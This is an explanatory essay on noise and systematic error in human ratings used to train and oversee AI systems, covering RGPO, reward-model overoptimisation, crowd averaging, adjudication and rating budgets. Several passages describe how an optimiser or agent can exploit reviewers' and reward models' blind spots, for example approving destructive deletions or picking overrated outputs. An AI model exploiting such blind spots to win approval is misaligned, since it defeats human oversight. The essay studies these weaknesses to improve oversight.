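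If reviewers are wrong more than half the time on some items, a predictor trained on their answers will learn the wrong answer for those items, even if it could represent the correct rule. Suppose 10% of proposed deletions would destroy the only copy of a file, but a faulty log hides this, so reviewers wrongly approve 80% of them. On all other requests, they make mistakes 5% of the time. Overall, 12.5% of the labels are wrong. If those mistakes were random, a predictor with enough labels could learn to be right every time. But here, a predictor that learns the usual answer to each kind of request will approve all the destructive deletions and be wrong 10% of the time.

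That predictor makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers but is more dangerous, because it stops none of the destructive deletions, and the reviewers would have stopped one in five.

Where the mistakes fall can matter more than how many there are. Diochnos describes an attacker who can choose which labels to change. The attacker may need to flip only slightly more than half of the labels on a chosen tenth of the items, or just over 5% of all labels, to make the learner wrong on those items. A learner with enough data can recover when 40% of labels are flipped at random. A blind spot that reviewers share can have the same effect as such an attacker, even though the reviewers don't mean to mislead anyone.

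### Trusting some annotators more

A developer can give more weight to answers from more accurate annotators. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance. An answer from someone who is right 90% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 9, while an answer from someone who is right 60% of the time changes them by a factor of 1.5. If one 90%-accurate annotator says "yes" and five 60%-accurate annotators say "no", "yes" is still slightly more likely, because 1.5⁵ is only 7.6.

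Without an answer key, the developer has to estimate the annotators' reliability and the correct answers together. Huang and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper criticised training methods for treating close votes like unanimous ones, propose a method for doing this called RGPO.

1. Estimate which AI answer is better in each comparison, or whether they are tied.
2. Estimate how often each annotator chooses the first answer, the second or a tie when each of these is correct.
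3. Use these rates to revise the estimates from the first step, and repeat until they settle.
4. Drop the comparisons that look like ties, and give the others more weight in training when reliable annotators agree about them.

The tests of RGPO used two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, two datasets, and three existing methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 benchmark scores and lowered the other four. With DPO and IPO, two of the three methods, no score rose by more than about three percentage points.

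RGPO improved the third method, SimPO, by up to 20 points, but much of that gain only recovered losses caused by ordinary SimPO training. On one dataset, ordinary SimPO training cut a Llama 3 model's win rate on difficult prompts from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, which was still lower than before the model was trained on those preferences.

For DPO on one dataset, simply removing the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about gave roughly half of RGPO's gain on difficult prompts, though less on the other benchmark. Ignoring close votes almost entirely doesn't seem to help. When Huang and colleagues set each comparison's weight equal to its measured agreement, so that a three-to-two vote counted for almost nothing, the gain on a benchmark adjusted for answer length disappeared. Under the gentler formula they preferred, with its scaling constant set to 1 and equally reliable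 annotators, a unanimous vote counts only about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two vote. But the harsher weights also made the training signal weaker overall, which could explain the difference in results.

These experiments used small models and updated only part of each one. One of the two datasets didn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. RGPO assumes that each comparison has a true preference. It estimates reliability from how well annotators' answers fit together, so if four of five annotators usually make the same mistake, it will rate the fifth as unreliable even though the fifth is right.

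The same thing can happen to people with a minority view. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and varied how often the groups disagreed. Standard weighting methods recovered the majority's view well but became worse at recovering the minority's as disagreement increased. The researchers' method, which estimates a separate answer for each group, recovered most of both. It requires the developer to know or infer who belongs to which group, and it assumes that everyone in a group has the same view. Removing inconsistent raters can also change the standard, as it would have in PluriHarms, where the more consistent half of raters gave higher harm scores.

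### Choosing the highest score

A predictor can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still fail when an AI system looks for outputs that the predictor scores highly. An output can score highly because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, so the highest-scoring outputs tend to be overrated.

Suppose the quality of an AI's outputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the predictor's score adds an independent error with the same distribution. If the system generates 100 outputs and picks the one with the highest score, that score will average 3.5. The output's true quality will average only 1.8, because on average half of the score is error. That is still much better than a random choice, which would average 0.

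Now suppose that 1% of outputs exploit a blind spot in the predictor. Their true quality is −3, but the predictor gives them a score of 8. The more outputs the system compares, the more likely it is to find one of these outputs.

| Outputs compared | Score, random errors only | True quality | Score, with blind spot | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
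| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.4 | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −3.0 |

With the blind spot, picking the highest-scoring of ten outputs works better than picking one at random, but picking the highest-scoring of 100 works worse. The score keeps rising as more outputs are compared, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was improving. A test on 100 random outputs would include only about one that exploits the blind spot, so it would barely affect the predictor's measured accuracy.

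Training an AI against a reward model is also a search for high scores, and it can go wrong in the same way. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, a little optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With much more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. The SimPO result is newer evidence that training on disputed preferences can make a model worse, though Huang and colleagues only suggest that ambiguous labels were the cause.

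A predictor's consistency makes this problem worse. A reviewer who wrongly approves a bad action one time in ten will still refuse it most times an AI proposes it. But a predictor may learn to approve the action from a few mistaken approvals in its training data, and the AI can then rely on that approval every time.

### Shared mistakes on tasks without clear criteria

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that systematic mistakes are a serious danger when AI agents take over research on making AI safe. They are concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging whether a body of evidence shows that an AI system is safe could be such a task. The researchers think systematic mistakes could lead people to deploy a dangerous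 system by accident, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive anyone.

They argue that if developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those the reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents may also make mistakes unlike those people usually look for, or use arguments that people can't evaluate.

AI agents that share training may make the same mistakes, so several findings that agree may be little better evidence than one. Suppose a safety assessment relies on five checks, each with a 20% chance of missing a certain danger. All five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always fail together.

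Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but do not measure how often it happens. The results for random and item-dependent mistakes do support their emphasis. More labels can overcome random mistakes, but collecting more from the same reviewers does not remove systematic ones. Trusted answers would expose those systematic mistakes, but they are harder to find without clear criteria.

The main reason for optimism is that a predictor may learn the right rule from cases people judge well and apply it to cases they don't. Goldberg's models were more accurate than most of the psychologists whose ratings they were based on. A developer could encourage this by training only on cases where human answers are known to be reliable. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalization one of the two leading approaches to fuzzy tasks, along with better methods of human oversight.

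"Give the correct answer" and "give the answer a reviewer would give" fit the reliable cases equally well, so the labels don't determine which rule a predictor will apply to harder cases. If its training also includes the reviewers' answers to hard cases, as it would in Christiano's counterfactual loop, copying their predictable mistakes will improve its score.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using people's mistakes as evidence about what they value. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of a contract because the log lists a second copy. A system given only the approval might infer that the reviewer doesn't mind losing the contract. If it were also given the reviewer's belief about the second copy, it could infer that they approve of deleting spare copies, and refuse to delete a contract that has no other copy.

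This requires a good model of what reviewers believe, and Lang and Forré's suggestion for getting one from the internals of existing AI models is preliminary. They also show that feedback can remain ambiguous. In the contract example, a reviewer who wants to keep the contract and one who doesn't care about it might both approve the deletion, so the system would need their answers on other cases to tell them apart.

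## Making human answers more consistent

A developer can also try to collect more consistent answers in the first place, by using more raters, asking clearer questions, letting raters discuss the questions, or giving them extra time or help from AI. Each of these takes money or effort and reduces some kinds of noise but not others.

### Averaging several people

Averaging answers from different people reduces level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise together. If k people rate each item independently, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

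reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one rating. If one supervisor's ratings of job performance have a reliability of 0.52, the average of four supervisors' ratings has a reliability of (4 × 0.52) / (1 + 3 × 0.52) = 0.81. Doubling the panel to eight would double the cost but raise this only to 0.90.

The formula treats everything that raters have in common as a real difference between the items, so it can't reveal a mistake they share. Suppose each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then

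σ²[r + (1 − r)/k].

Extra raters shrink the second term but not the first. The table shows what happens when r is 0.2.

| Raters | Variance of the average error | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40σ² | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.28σ² | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.22σ² | 4.6 |
| No limit | 0.20σ² | 5 |

Even with this mild correlation, no number of raters is worth more than five independent ones.

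Averaging usually helps. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* tested it on 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas and found that the crowd did better overall than its average member. But a crowd can also be badly wrong. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions in which visitors to Dutch casinos estimated how many objects a large container held. In 2015 the average guess was 86% too high, and about half of the individual guesses were closer. (This was a geometric mean, which limits the influence of huge guesses. The ordinary mean was about ten times the true number.)

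Majority votes can make shared mistakes worse. In the earlier example of the faulty log, one reviewer would stop 20% of the destructive deletions, but a majority of three would stop only 10%, even if they decided independently. Requiring all three to approve would stop 49%, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of safe requests, this rule would block 14% of them.

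### Asking the same person again

If a second reviewer is unavailable, a developer can ask the first one again and average the answers. This reduces only occasion noise.

The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 471 people in the immediate group and 140 in the delayed group.

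| | Squared error of first guess | Squared error of average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Original, three weeks later | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Replication, immediate | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Replication, three weeks later | 517 | 467 | 10% |

The second guesses were worse than the first on average, so people had not simply looked up the answers. Averaging still helped because the two guesses often had different errors. The replication confirmed this benefit but gave only mixed evidence that waiting increases it.

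Asking another person usually helps more. In the casino competitions, averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. van Dolder and van den Assem show that even unlimited guesses from one person are worth only

1 + σ²/τ²

people, where σ² is the squared occasion noise and τ² is the variance of lasting differences between people. After they allowed for practice, this limit was about 1.5.

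The limit would be higher where people differ less from one another. If occasion noise makes up a share w of system noise, the limit is 1/(1 − w), which is about 1.7 for supervisors' job ratings, 4 for the text labels that workers repeated two weeks apart, and 5 for diagnoses of atypia. Asking the same pathologist about atypia several times could therefore be almost as useful as asking several pathologists, but only if the pathologist had forgotten the earlier answers. Guesses by the same casino visitor had a correlation above 0.8 when submitted together and about 0.5 when submitted several weeks apart.

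An experiment on yes/no judgments found another problem with asking people the same question repeatedly. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people each judged whether 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person, going through all the pairs three times in one session.

| Correct answers | All pairs | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 81.8% | 85.0% | 78.7% |
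| One person's three answers, averaged | 84.0% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Three people's answers, averaged | 88.5% | 95.2% | 81.7% |

Averaging one person's answers raised overall accuracy but made it slightly harder to catch mismatched faces. Participants became more willing to answer "same" as the session went on. For a passport check, where missing an impostor may be the more serious error, averaging three quick answers from one officer could be worse than using one. When a second group waited a week between attempts, averaging one person's answers raised accuracy on mismatches from 77.3% to 79.9%. But the delay made no clear difference to the gain in overall accuracy.

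### Clearer questions and smaller parts

Shared rules can reduce level noise and stable pattern noise, as sentencing guidelines and structured interviews suggest. They help most when people disagree because they are using different definitions. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes an example in which three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease. Some specialists counted certain deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two optic disc widths of the centre of vision, while the protocol allowed only one. Agreeing on a definition settled which rule to use, which collecting more independent opinions would not have done.

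Evidence for other kinds of structure is weaker. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had nearly the same kappa whether they chose between AI answers or rated them on a fixed scale, so a scale alone may not help. Worked examples could show raters what each point on the scale means. But an hour of training made no significant difference to how consistently the ten pathologists scored PD-L1.

Splitting a judgment into parts can give a person a new way to think about it. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* tested this by having people estimate an unknown quantity from simpler ones. The method can make a second estimate from the same person more useful, but asking someone else was still better.

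For approvals, a developer must also decide how to combine the separate answers. Suppose a deletion must pass four checks, and a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe request on each. The reviewer will approve a safe request only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time and, if they judge it twice, will reach the same overall verdict only 70% of the time. With a single question and a 5% error rate, the two verdicts would match 90.5% of the time. The separate answers are useful because they show which check caused a refusal, so someone can review it. But the four checks will make verdicts more consistent only if each is much easier to answer than the original question.

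### Discussion and adjudication

Reviewers should record their own answers before they see anyone else's, because discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* reports an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their estimates after seeing those of others. Their estimates became more alike, but the group's accuracy did not improve. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* compares majority votes on 25 questions. In one session, the majority was right on 24 questions when people answered independently and on 17 when they could be influenced by others. Independent answers did better in every session except one, which was a tie.

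Seeing other people's answers raises r in the variance formula. But discussion can also correct errors when one person has noticed something the others missed. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, cites evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, but treats its effect on AI alignment as an open question.

Krause and colleagues show that discussion among experts can change reference labels. The three retina specialists first graded each photograph independently on a five-point scale, then discussed every photograph they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, 113 received a different grade from the majority vote. The consensus grade was more severe for 97 of these and less severe for 16.

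Individual specialists caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Taking a majority vote corrected some individual mistakes and raised this to 88% (185 of 210), and discussion identified the other 25 cases. Discussion also helped the specialists tell real damage from marks left by dust or the camera lens, and define the boundaries between grades more precisely.

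These percentages may be too high, because the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed about. A case that all three missed would have stayed in the data as healthy and not been counted as an error. If their errors were independent, three specialists who miss 25%, 25% and 18% of cases would all miss the same case about 1% of the time, and more often if the same cases are hard for everyone.

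Better labels changed how much sharper images appeared to help the researchers' AI model. When they scored the model against the majority vote, sharper images improved its detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1%. The same change raised its ROC AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the consensus instead. One likely reason is that the first signs of the disease are tiny bulges in blood vessels, which people often overlook and which can occupy less than one pixel in a low-resolution image. If the model detected bulges that most graders had missed, scoring it against the majority vote would have counted those correct detections as errors.

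Adjudication takes a lot of expert time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22% of the images for developing their model. They used these images to choose the model's settings and trained it on ordinary labels. The final model performed about as well as individual specialists. They credit the adjudicated labels with much of the improvement, but they also used more training data and a newer model design. They did not test the same model with settings chosen using majority-vote labels, so it is unclear how much adjudication helped.

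### More time

Christiano expected reviewers in the counterfactual loop to make fewer errors because they could spend longer on each decision. Their answers might also become more consistent, depending on how they use the extra time.

If spending four times as long gave a reviewer four independent impressions to average, the random part of the reviewer's judgment would halve. In the cutoff model, the chance of giving two different answers to a case one standard deviation from the cutoff would fall from 27% to 4.4%, but for a case exactly at the cutoff it would stay at 50%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because impressions formed in one sitting are unlikely to be independent, as the casino guesses suggest. Extra research could even make answers less consistent if the reviewer found different material each time.

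The little evidence on whether reflection makes people's answers more consistent is not encouraging. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a study by Shiell and colleagues in which 92 Australians judged how good or bad certain states of health would be, on three occasions over five weeks. The reliability of their answers was 0.55. Some participants also received a booklet explaining what their earlier answers implied, and were asked to consider whether they still agreed. The researchers found no evidence that the booklet had an effect, but they found some sign that answers varied less with repetition.

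Time spent on research can also increase confidence in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers.

1. Participants said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, an AI model, and learned that such answers were usually but not always correct. Half of the participants also received research guidelines written by GPT-4.
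3. They gave new probabilities, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the guidelines and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Research increased their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer.

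Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so some of the questions may have misled people even without it. The experiment also measured accuracy and confidence, not whether people would give the same answer again. To test Christiano's idea directly, researchers could give people either five minutes or an hour on the same cases, then repeat the test once they had forgotten their answers.

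AISI points out that longer reviews, even if they help, produce fewer labels. A reviewer who spends an hour on each case instead of five minutes produces one label an hour instead of twelve.

### Help from AI

An AI assistant can make people agree more by helping them find the right answer, or by giving them all the same suggestion to copy. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 75% of yes/no questions, independently. They will agree 62.5% of the time. If both receive the same suggestion, which is also right 75% of the time, and each independently copies it on 60% of questions, their agreement will rise to 76% but their accuracy will stay at 75%. If they always copy it, they will always agree but still be wrong on a quarter of the questions.

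Copying also makes asking more people less useful. A majority of three independent reviewers would be right 84% of the time, but three reviewers who always copied the same suggestion would be right only 75% of the time.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people may confirm an AI's labels because they seem plausible, especially on subjective tasks. If a developer then uses those labels to score a similar AI, that AI will look more accurate than it is. This risk is particularly relevant to predictive oversight, where the suggested labels might come from the same predictor that the human labels are supposed to check.

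A person and an AI together can beat either one alone even if the person can't spot the AI's mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20% of a set of yes/no questions and would have to guess the rest, while the AI is right on 75% of the questions the person knows and 75% of the others. If the person answers what they know and accepts the AI's answer otherwise, the team will be right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the person alone and 75% for the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains some of the success of an earlier experiment on human oversight. The strategy would stop helping once the AI correctly answered every question the person knows.

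Bridgers and colleagues distinguish between giving human raters an AI assistant and combining separate judgments from people and AI. The second approach, which they call hybridization, gives more weight to whichever is likely to be better in each case, for example based on confidence. It keeps people from copying the AI, but also from using a helpful explanation.

A developer who wants to use an assistant can record each reviewer's answer before and after showing the suggestion. Showing suggestions for only a random half of the items would reveal how they affect agreement. To find out whether the suggestions also make reviewers more accurate, the developer needs some items with known answers, including ones where the suggestion is wrong.

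### How to spend 1,000 ratings

Suppose a company can buy 1,000 human ratings of its AI agent's actions. It could spend them in several ways.

| Purchase | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one rating each | Comparing predictors or estimating how often one matches people | Cannot show how often people disagree |
| 333 items, three ratings each | Getting more dependable labels for particular items | Covers a third as many items |
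| 800 items, with two extra ratings for 100 of them | Estimating noise while still covering many items | Gives only a rough estimate of noise |

One rating per item is usually best for choosing the better of two predictors. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved this for yes/no classifiers when the budget is large enough, and a check of nearly five billion combinations of settings suggests it also holds for small budgets. The result assumes that each item has a correct answer and that reviewers are more likely to be right than wrong.

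Suppose one predictor is right 80% of the time, another 85%, and each reviewer 80%, all independently. With 1,000 items rated once each, the better predictor has about a 96% chance of getting the higher score. Rating each item three times would make the majority label right 89.6% of the time, but the same number of ratings would cover only 333 items. The better predictor's chance would then fall to about 91%, because the more accurate labels don't make up for the smaller sample.

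In the same example, however, three ratings per item become the better choice once preparing each item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one rating. This might happen if the company had to run an agent for hours to produce each item. Dorner and Hardt also note that their result can fail if reviewers' mistakes consistently favour the worse predictor.

Evidence from real ratings is mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible. The results probably differ partly because the second paper's method uses the variation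 in people's responses, whereas Dorner and Hardt reduce the responses to one majority label. A developer who wants to predict the full distribution of human answers needs several answers to the same item.

The number of different raters also matters. Each rater's habits affect many items, so a thousand ratings from five people are less informative than a thousand independent ratings. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another, and reliable comparisons required larger budgets.

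To estimate noise, the company could have reviewers rate 800 items once. For a random 100 of these, it would also ask a different reviewer, and ask the original reviewer again several weeks later. If a predictor matches 80% of the answers, the standard error of that figure would be 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the same 1,000 ratings each went to a different item. That small loss of precision is worth accepting to find out whether people's answers are consistent.

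The noise estimates would be imprecise. If reviewers gave the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish good consistency from very poor consistency. But if two reviewers agreed 73% of the time, the estimated share of occasion noise would be 74% (20% disagreement with themselves divided by 27% disagreement with each other), and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The company would need many more repeats to decide whether to ask the same reviewers again or find new ones.

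If the ratings are for training, the best choice also depends on the budget and the quality of the labels. Dorner and Hardt cite one study in which repeated labels helped some simple models when the labels were very noisy, and another in which labelling more items was better for language models with realistic noise. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared high-quality labels costing $1 with weaker ones costing 10 cents, averaging results over five yes/no tasks. It was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture with $256 to $1,024, and only high-quality labels with more than $1,024.

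None of the three purchases in the table is large enough to study rare failures, because a random sample of that size would contain hardly any of them. The company should therefore sample suspicious actions more often, with known probabilities, and correct for this when estimating overall rates.
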